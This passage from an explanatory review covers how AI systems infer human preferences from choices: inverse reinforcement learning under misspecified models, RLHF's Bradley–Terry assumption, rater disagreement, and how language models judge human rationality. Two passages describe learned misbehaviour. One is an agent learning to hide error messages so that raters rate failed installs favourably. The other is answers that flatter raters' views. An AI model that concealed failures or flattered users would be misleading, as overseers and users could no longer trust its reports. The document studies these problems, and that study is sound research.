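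An adviser who treats distorted probabilities as mistakes and the value of money as a preference would tell Carl not to give up the even chance for less than 50, but would tell Dana that 33 is fair.

More answers, especially about gambles with two different prizes, would separate the two if their parameters stayed the same in the meantime, but there is reason to doubt that they would. Plonsky and colleagues note that seeing the outcomes of earlier choices strongly affects what people choose next, even when they already know the exact probabilities and so learn nothing new, so parameters fitted to someone's first five choices may no longer describe that person by the twentieth.

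It is harder to check whether a person's parameters carry over from one kind of task to another. Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101, which has ten million choices, nor its successor, which is 3.5 times the size, follows the same person through different experiments. They therefore cannot show whether someone who is patient about money is also patient about food, or whether someone cautious with gambles is also cautious about their health. To find out, researchers would need to give the same people many tasks, preferably months apart.

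The tasks are also short and abstract. The median session in Psych-101, including the instructions, is about 4,200 tokens long, or several pages of text. Most participants come from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and their key presses have little effect on their lives. When choosing a career or a place to live, people may think harder, and they can ask friends, change their minds and put the decision off. Predicting key presses well is therefore weak evidence that a model would predict these decisions well.

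Tests on decisions with lasting consequences are rarer. Liang mentions one in which machine learning predicted people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models. But these forecasts rely on records of many other people's careers, so they may be of little use to someone considering a path few people have taken.

### Where theories hold up and where they fall behind

Economic and psychological theories predict almost as well as the best available methods in several settings that Liang reviews. These include the values people put on gambles with two or three outcomes and known probabilities, and the average rate of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemma games. Learned predictors do much better than the theories when people don't know the probabilities, choose between many different pairs of gambles, or play games that vary widely. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic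 decision making* (2025), for example, a neural network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games predicted people's moves better than the leading theories. Oh and Gobet describe a similar result for planning, where a network trained on 82.8 million moves in a game of four-in-a-row revealed systematic errors in a psychological model of how players look ahead.

Models based on theory predict choices better than flexible machine learning methods when the situation changes. Liang describes work by Andrews and colleagues (2024), who trained models of risky choice on one set of data and tested them on another. Flexible methods predicted better when the training and test data came from the same source, but economic models transferred better when the new data involved different gambles. A similar result holds outside the laboratory, where economic models gave better recommendations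 than flexible methods for cash-transfer programmes in new places. This matters for a machine that acts on people's behalf, because its actions will put people in situations that the training data did not cover.

Researchers can also use a learned predictor to improve a theory. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used a language model to generate the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. A formal model of this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted, the researchers found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A simple model that blended the two rules scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

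Even the repaired model does not explain why people combine the ratings this way. They may be saving effort, or they may trust a majority nearly as much as one good expert. Both explanations fit the choices in this experiment, but they predict different choices when the stakes are high enough to make careful weighing worthwhile.

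## How far off are the inferred preferences when the model of choice is wrong?

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person goes through 99 boring days before reaching a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boredom is very wrong about their values but predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the correct goal could predict every day correctly, but only if it also has the right plan. If it wrongly predicts rest on two of the days, its accuracy is 98%, and a learner that selects for accuracy will pick the model with the wrong values. Longer plans make this worse because the day that reveals the goal becomes a smaller share of the data.

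Finer predictions might favour the right model, because people who work towards a goal do a boring task differently from people who like it, for example by skipping the parts that don't matter. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable, but they note that for years the programs that best predicted the next word treated a sentence as a simple string, even though linguists believed that sentences have a tree structure. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100. However, the learner would need some idea of the goal to know which predictions those are, and it may have no data on them. For example, a website's logs show a student reading course notes on most days, but rarely show the exam or the internship that followed.

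A model can predict a person's choices perfectly and still be wrong about their preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a noisy optimiser can reproduce any policy that gives every action some chance, if each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability. For the tea drinker, rewards of −0.31 for tea and −1.31 for coffee reproduce the 73% rate of choosing tea. The same method fits the choices of a procrastinator or a compulsive gambler. If the person doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, the learner still gets a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

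### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors in the usual choice models still let a learner infer the right preferences. They consider a learner with unlimited data, so it knows the person's policy. The learner assumes that the person chooses according to a model f, but the person follows some other process g. It then looks for a reward function that would produce the person's policy under f. The model f is *robust* to g if every reward function the learner could find in this way is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that the learner would find an equivalent reward function if f were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

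The inferred and true rewards can be equivalent in two senses. In the weaker sense, they have the same best policies, which is enough for a machine that can carry out a best policy. In the stricter sense, they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine has to choose between imperfect policies.

A learner that assumes people choose perfectly cannot tolerate any error under either standard. It fails the stricter standard even when the person does choose perfectly, because someone who always picks tea over coffee and water never reveals whether they prefer coffee to water.

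The Boltzmann model does better. It tolerates only a wrong β by the stricter standard, but by the weaker one it tolerates any pattern of errors in which the best action is still the most likely one in every situation. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule can therefore correct for occasional slips, but it treats a habitual mistake, such as the procrastinator's waiting, as the best action.

In the third common model, *maximum causal entropy*, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their future choices varied, and a parameter α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose one café serves ten drinks worth 1 each and another serves a single drink worth 2. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser goes to the first café 27% of the time. With α = 1, the ten options add a bonus of about 2.3, and a maximum-entropy chooser goes there 79% of the time. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule for the maximum-entropy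 chooser would infer that they prefer the worse drinks. By the stricter standard, the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong α.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong description of the environment, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would give one.

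### Small errors that reverse a preference

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the two standards with a distance between reward functions, so that small errors can be studied. The calculation removes every difference that doesn't affect how policies are ranked, scales both rewards to the same size, and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated. A small distance guarantees low regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

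By this measure, a learner with a slightly wrong discount rate can infer a reward as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. A small example, based on one in the paper, shows how. Each morning a woman either goes straight to work, which is worth 0, or stops at the gym first. The gym session is worth −8 to her. Feeling fit afterwards is worth 10, but it comes one step later, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Going to the gym is therefore worth −8 + 9 = 1 in total, and with β = 1 she goes on 73% of mornings.

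The learner infers from the 73% that the total is 1. If it wrongly assumes that delay multiplies rewards by 0.8, any value x for the session and y for the after-effect will fit as long as x + 0.8y = 1. For example, x = 81 and y = −100 fit, but they describe a woman who loves exercise and dreads how she feels later. At her real discount rate, these values make the gym worth 81 − 90 = −9, which reverses her preference. A learner that assumed the correct rate would also find many pairs, but all of them would favour the gym.

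A smaller error in the discount rate can still cause the reversal. With an assumed rate of 0.89, the values 891 and −1,000 fit her behaviour and also make the gym worth −9 at the true rate. As the error shrinks, the same reversal requires larger and larger rewards that almost cancel after discounting.

The mistake can stay hidden for a long time. A machine that kept using the wrong rate for the same morning decision would recommend the gym, because its two errors cancel. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the related point that learners with a correct choice model need the exact reward only to plan for a different environment or discount rate, or to interpret the reward itself. Those are the main reasons to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour.

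A wrong model of the environment causes similar errors. Suppose a person on ice tries to step right and is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 on ice, so they lead to the same behaviour there, and a learner that accounts for the ice will find either acceptable. If the learner wrongly assumes dry ground, where every step goes straight, it will treat the two rewards as favouring opposite directions. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about the outcomes of actions can have such an effect.

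The 2024 paper leaves open whether similar results hold for people who discount hyperbolically, but the gym example suggests that they can. Over a single step of delay, hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward by 1 ÷ (1 + k), so a true k of 0.11 and an assumed k of 0.25 give discount factors of about 0.9 and 0.8, as before, and the same reversal. Over longer periods, people who discount this way also change their minds, which the example leaves out.

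Even with the right discount rate, a small error in the learner's model of behaviour can lead it to infer the wrong preference. Suppose the gym session is worth −8.99 to one woman and −9.01 to another, and both value the after-effect at 10. The first slightly prefers going and goes on 50.25% of mornings, while the second slightly prefers not going and goes on 49.75%. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs, with nearly identical behaviour but opposite preferences, exist under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models and every other model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards. The learner therefore has no guarantee of getting even the rough order of policies right unless its model of behaviour is perfect.

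If a machine confused the two women, either one would lose only 0.01 a day. This still counts as a complete failure under the distance, which measures regret relative to what is at stake. However, a learner can't always tell when the stakes are low, because a woman who values the gym at 1 but chooses very erratically, with β = 0.01, also goes on 50.25% of mornings.

### When better models do give better rewards

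Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too began with a negative theorem. They show that when actions can vary continuously, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

Suppose someone setting a dial between 0 and 1 likes settings near 0, but is also strangely drawn to an extremely narrow range around 0.7. A learner that sees only one setting, 0.7, infers that the person likes settings of about 0.7. Because the range is so narrow, the person hardly ever lands in it, so the learner's model is nearly right about their behaviour in general but wrong about the one action it saw. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the data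 the learner happens to collect.

Their positive theorem rules out such quirks by assumption:

average squared error of the inferred reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is 0 when the two are identical. The number c comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of any action's probability curves downwards by at least c in every direction as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, a more accurate model of the person lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward.

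Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for particular biases. If the model has the wrong discount rate, D is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. But this limit can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true rate of 0.8 and an assumed rate of 0.9, the formula gives 40, which is larger than D can be in such a problem. The limit shows that the error disappears as the model improves, but gives little information about how large the error is for a given model.

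The experiments give a better idea of typical errors. In small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a game called Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the choice model.

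The researchers then collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. The learner had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. The researchers first gave the learner a model of a nearly perfect player, then mixed in more and more of the imitation program. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the mixture came closer to the human behaviour.

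This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number and each change moved the model straight towards the correct one. In practice, an improvement may remove one error and leave or introduce another. For instance, adding impatience to a model of Lunar Lander players would not explain why they misjudge gravity.

### Why both results can hold

The positive and negative theorems make different assumptions about what the learner knows beforehand. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward. Skalse and Abate object that this is usually false, and that it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the difference between reward parameters, since two rewards can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders, as in the example of the two women at the gym.

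The gym example can produce either result. If the learner already knows that the session is worth −8, it has to infer only the value of feeling fit. It infers 11.25 instead of 10 if it assumes a discount rate of 0.8, and 10.11 if it assumes 0.89. The error in the inferred value shrinks as the assumed rate approaches the true one, as in the positive theorem. If the learner knows neither the value of the session (x) nor the value of feeling fit (y), any pair on the line x + 0.8y = 1 fits, including pairs that reverse her preference.

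The size of the error therefore depends heavily on how many possible rewards the learner considers. A learner given only a few features to weigh, such as travel time and tolls, may be close to the favourable case. In an extreme example from the 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate, only one event in the environment carries a reward, and a wrong discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. But a shorter list of possible rewards helps only if the true reward is on it, and nobody knows how to write such a list for what someone wants from life.

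Observing the same person in different circumstances can also rule out the extreme solutions. Suppose that on some mornings the woman knows there is a 50% chance that a crowded train will spoil the after-effect of the gym. The gym is then worth −8 + 4.5 = −3.5, and she goes on only 3% of those mornings. A learner that still assumes a rate of 0.8 gets a second equation, x + 0.4y = −3.5. The only solution to both equations is x = −8 and y = 11.25, so its error is no worse than when it was given the value of the session in advance.

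*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method in which the learner chooses the environments where it will watch an expert. The learner first tries each available environment, then returns to those that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) had concluded that no standard model could guarantee a reward that still works when the environment changes, but their result applies to a learner that sees only one environment.

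Villin and colleagues also extend their guarantees to experts who don't follow the assumed choice model. The guarantees then include an extra error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best. This error should be small for a skilled robot operator but may be large for a procrastinator. The method also still needs a known list of features.

### Options the person never considered

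A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet will wrongly infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the preferred packet is worth 2 more to the shopper and β = 1, one purchase makes an initially undecided robot 88% confident that they prefer the expensive packet. It should have learned nothing about which packet they prefer, because they saw only one.

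The researchers tested several versions of this mistake in four simulated grid worlds containing lava, with 24 cases of each. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. Regret in the table is relative to a robot that knew the real options, so it is negative when the mistake happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
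|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of almost 25. In these cases, the person picks the best of several bad routes, but the robot's list contains only better routes. The person therefore appears to have taken the worst route available, and the robot infers that they like lava and long journeys.

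The first two rows mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that mistakes about the options cause no loss on average if the person would make the same choice from either set, and if the robot is equally likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Designers probably don't make the two mistakes equally often, because it is easier to list everything on a shelf than to know what a shopper noticed.

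The paper suggests giving the robot a long list of options to make the disasters in the last row less likely. This would not help in the peanut example, where the robot went wrong because its list was too long. A similar problem arose in a more realistic experiment in the paper. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square called the "goal", although the best route avoided the lava and never reached that square. The robot assumed that the person had considered this route and rejected it, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

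### People who teach and people who just act

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone just crossing the park uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass. Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that the grass is allowed and sees a person on the pavement. Its confidence falls to 33% if it assumes the person is just crossing, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher can therefore become certain that the grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

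It is safer for a robot to mistake teaching for ordinary behaviour than the reverse. Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake never leads to a worse result than the second in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. A robot that assumes ordinary behaviour responds as well as possible to ordinary people, so it does at least as well with them as a robot that expects teaching. A person who teaches successfully can only improve on that result.

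They then used routes from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. The robot that expected teaching was slightly worse at inferring which colours were dangerous even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary model. In simulations, this mix of people reduced the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%, which is not enough to explain its poor results with real people.

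A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted the routes much better than either model alone, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences about the tiles. Milli and Dragan give a small proof that a better predictor can be worse at inference. To illustrate with shopping, suppose thrifty shoppers make three purchases, two of a cheap brand and one of a standard brand. Fussy shoppers make six, two of the standard brand and four of a luxury one. Model 1 matches both groups' habits exactly. Model 2 swaps the fussy shoppers' probabilities, so it predicts that they buy the standard brand two thirds of the time.

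Model 1 gives the nine purchases four times the probability that Model 2 does. But the learner has to work out which group made each purchase, and only purchases of the standard brand are ambiguous. If it starts by assuming that the two groups are equally common, Model 1 gives a 50% chance that a standard purchase came from a fussy shopper. Model 2 gives 67%, which is correct, since fussy shoppers made two of the three. The starting assumption is wrong, because fussy shoppers made twice as many purchases as the other group, and Model 2's error happens to compensate. With the right starting assumption, Model 1 would also give 67%. Improving one part of a learner can therefore make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

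### Irrationality as information

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that irrational people are often easier to learn from than rational people when the choice model is correct. In its example, a driver who plans well merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so an observer learns nothing about this preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so an observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can infer the preference. The tea drinker's occasional coffees are informative in the same way.

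The researchers simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing the formula that a perfect planner uses. Some simulated people were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and others ignored rewards beyond a certain point. The learner watched them in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions and knew the exact form of the irrationality. When each bias was set to its most informative strength, the learner inferred the reward better from 30 irrational actions than from 30 rational ones, for every type except a version of prospect theory. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

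The benefit depends on recognising the bias. When the learner treated systematically irrational people as rational but noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour entirely. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the noisy-rational one. This fits the more optimistic theorem. The short list of 64 rewards probably helped, because it excluded very large rewards that almost cancel out.

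Each simulated person had only one kind of irrationality. Chan and colleagues note that real people have several at once, some of which nobody has described yet.

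## What model of choice does training on human feedback assume?

Companies that build chatbots infer preferences from huge numbers of choices, using one of the simplest models of choice. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually tune it by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from many such picks to score any answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A popular variant, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it relies on the same formula for how raters choose.

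### The Boltzmann rule with two options

If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, the Boltzmann rule gives the probability that the rater picks A:

P(A) = exp(β × r(A)) ÷ (exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r(A)) leaves only the gap between the rewards:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the *Bradley–Terry model*, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in a 1952 paper on ranking from paired comparisons. With β = 1, a gap of 1 means the higher-valued option is chosen 73% of the time, as with tea and coffee. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 5 to 99.3%.

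Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. If the reward model gives A a reward 2 higher than B's and the rater picks A, the penalty is only 0.13. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 2.13, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

### What the formula leaves out

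The formula doesn't include who the rater is, how carefully they read or what they know. A rater who skims two long answers may be comparing only their opening paragraphs, and one who doesn't know the subject may pick an answer that is confident but wrong. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, points out that the formula reduces many different considerations to one number. Training also treats each of a rater's judgements as independent of the earlier ones, although people's standards shift as they work through a batch.

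Raters also like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in a widely used set of comparisons. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 more to a rater than its rival, but the rival flatters the rater's opinions, which adds 1.5 to its appeal when the rater chooses. The rater will pick the accurate answer only 38% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score the flattering one 0.5 higher. Hiring more raters with the same bias would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

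Raters may not be trying to report their own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe evidence that raters who believe they are shaping a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want it to have. The researchers suggest treating a rater's choice as a survey response, which depends on how the question is asked, rather than as an observation of a stable preference.

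### Two groups of raters, one reward

Even careful, honest raters cause problems if they want different things. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer short answers, while the other 40% need detailed ones and care much more about the difference.

| Raters | Share | Value of short minus detailed | How often they pick short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer short | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Need detail | 40% | −5 | 0.7% |
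| Everyone together | 100% | −0.8 on average | 53.1% |

The reward model is fitted only to the 53.1% figure, so it rates short answers as better by 0.12, although detailed answers are better by 0.8 on average. A difference of 0.12 implies that people are close to indifferent, but nobody in either group is. If the assistant gives everyone short answers, people lose an average of 2 compared with each getting the kind they prefer.

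The error arises because the formula's choice probabilities level off near 100% as preferences get stronger. Someone who values detail at 5 picks it 99.3% of the time, so someone who values it at 10 can hardly pick it more often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that pooling raters in this way ranks answers by *Borda count*, roughly how often an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative, instead of by average value. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college, and the pooled reward gives too little weight to a low-income minority who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US government aid. The paper proposes learning a distribution of rewards for each answer. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that raters disagree or are applying different standards, but they still have to decide whose standard to use.

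In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how badly pooling can serve users. They give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model and divide the best average value that any policy could achieve by the average value users actually get. When β is large, the lowest worst-case ratio that any method can guarantee is about β ÷ 2. *Nash learning*, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β or without limit once developers add the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more carefully because nearly consistent choices hide how strong a preference is, as with someone who always picks tea. Real groups of users may never come near these worst cases.

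### Fitting the noise

The smallest change to the model is to keep the formula and measure β. A wrong β can distort the inferred reward when feedback is scarce. It can also do so when a system combines comparisons with demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, because one type may be much harder to give than the other. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β for each type of feedback by first asking people to give feedback according to a reward function the learner already had. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which type of feedback to ask for next.

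In simulations, the fitted β also partly compensated for some biases that the formula omits, such as short-sightedness, but not for excessive optimism about what would happen. Seven people is a tiny sample, and the calibration step is awkward outside a laboratory. A company can ask raters to pretend that they care only about brevity, but they may not make the same mistakes when pretending as when they judge for themselves.

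### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The next correction concerns tasks with many steps, where raters compare two short clips of behaviour. The standard formula adds up the rewards within each clip. Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the formula predicts that raters will be evenly split.

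Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

The first van has made no mistakes, so its regret is 0. The second has spent 2 and is now seven steps away, for a total cost of 9 when 5 would have been enough, so its regret is 4. The formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

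Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of such a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret formula assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, against 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The gain is modest, but when data were scarce, the regret formula more often led to a nearly optimal driver. With about 180 comparisons or more, both formulas always did.

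The theoretical difference is larger. If each step is worth +1 instead of −1, the van's best strategy is to keep driving around collecting rewards and never arrive. But adding the same constant to every step doesn't affect comparisons between the summed rewards of equally long clips, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two tasks, whereas comparisons based on regret can. Using regret assumes that raters recognise good decisions when they see them, which becomes less plausible as the task gets harder.

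Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two formulas mostly coincide for an ordinary chatbot, because developers treat a whole answer as a single step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the main method of tuning language models follows from either formula. The choice of formula should matter more for agents that work for hours. A rater who watches ten minutes of an agent's debugging may be judging whether the approach was sensible or whether it happened to work, and the same approval means something different under each formula.

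Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to make raters fit the formula instead of changing the formula to fit the raters. Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward made their choices follow the chosen formula closely, but this requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people to apply a formula also worked, but the effect disappeared when they moved to a new task, possibly because applying the rule was tiring. Rewording the question, which takes little effort, gave cleaner data for some formulas in some settings. Whether data collected in these ways are also closer to what people want depends on whether the formula was the right way to express it.

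### Gains, losses and hidden failures

Prospect theory also inspired KTO (Ethayarajh et al., 2024), a training method in which raters mark single answers as good or bad. KTO measures how much more likely the tuned model is than the original model to give an answer, compares this with a reference point, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve, so changes far from the reference point count for less. Developers can also weight bad answers more heavily than good ones. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

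This is good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence that raters judge text the way prospect theory describes. The theory's curves were measured on gambles for money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original curve with one that is easier to train. The method can be useful even if raters don't experience a bad paragraph as a financial loss. Thumbs up and down are also cheaper to collect than comparisons, which may be the larger benefit.

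*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using the average reward under that belief. Suppose an agent fails to install a program, where success is worth 1 and failure −1. If the log shows the error, the rater values the attempt at −1. If the agent has suppressed all error messages, the rater sees an empty log, thinks there is an 80% chance that everything went well, and values the attempt at 0.6. The rater therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 83% of the time, and ordinary RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors.

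A learner that accounted for the 80% could interpret the choice as a misinformed person's preference for success. Lang and colleagues prove that this correction sometimes recovers the true reward. In other cases, several rewards still fit the rater's choices, even when the learner has an exact model of the rater's beliefs. In practice, someone also has to find out raters' beliefs, which vary with their expertise and with what the agent shows them.

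### How rational do language models expect people to be?

A chatbot also has to work out what its user wants during a conversation. No one gives it a formula for this, so any assumptions it makes about human choice come from its training. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict which gamble a person would take in 9,831 of the problems on which Peterson and colleagues had trained their network. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher average payout, whereas people's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what humans do.

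Liu and colleagues then reversed the task. An observer sees someone choose one bundle of sweets over others and judges how strongly the choice shows a liking for a particular sweet. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. But people interpret one another as more rational than they are, so an assistant can guess a user's wants just as a thoughtful friend would and make the same mistakes. The experiment can't reveal these mistakes because it compares the model's guesses with other people's guesses, not with what the chooser wanted.

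The models in that study date from 2024. Later tests found related errors. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the best pick is about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best pick is about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads perfectly rational players to 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, correctly picked higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists. But they still overestimated how strategically people would play, and often lost as a result.

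*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on twelve tasks, including the same game. The best won 17% of their sessions against people, though that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people were in each session. GPT-5.4, which reasons before it answers, solved 96% of questions from an economics olympiad and won 8% of its sessions. The older GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, solved 78% and won 17%. Claude Opus 5 did well at both, so skill at economics doesn't necessarily make a model worse at the game. The responses of leading general-purpose models had only 53 to 70% of the spread of people's responses, compared with 93% for Centaur. But Centaur was among the worst at predicting individuals, and Claude Opus 5 was the best.

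Tuning may be part of the cause. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used data from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments to compare language models before and after tuning. The tuned versions almost always predicted people's responses less well. The effect was small, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.16 over four generations. The tuned models' best guesses were also less accurate, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain the effect. Adding details such as a person's age and nationality made almost no difference. Tuning on people's actual choices, as with Centaur, improved predictions even on new tasks, so the problem lies in what developers tune for.

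Other researchers study models' own choices, which are weaker evidence of how the models represent people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) find that larger and newer models give more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

Simulated participants are not always more rational than people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers a forecasting task in which people overreacted to news in a stable market and slightly underreacted in an unstable one. The simulated participants reacted less than people in both markets, so they were closer than people to the best forecast in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one.

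Similar choices can also have different causes. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked twelve models to choose between standard and premium products. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, instead of a routine replacement, more than doubled the rate at which the average model chose premium, and people shift in the same direction. According to the theory the researchers tested, people shift because they come to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A chatbot that used the same reasoning to predict a shopper's choices could be right about today's purchase but wrong about what the shopper would do after a price rise.

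A chatbot can also make the opposite error and treat a person's mistake as a preference. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models copy human behaviour even when that behaviour reveals nothing about what people want, or when the text labels it as an example of bias.

### Why such a crude model works

Comparing two answers is easier than the tasks in earlier sections because the rater doesn't have to plan, wait for a reward or resist temptation. Most of the biases that ruin inference from long sequences of actions therefore have little effect here. The Boltzmann rule also tolerates many kinds of error as long as people choose the better option more often than not. If 60% of raters spot the better answer, the reward model will still rank it higher, though its estimate of the gap between the two answers will be wrong.

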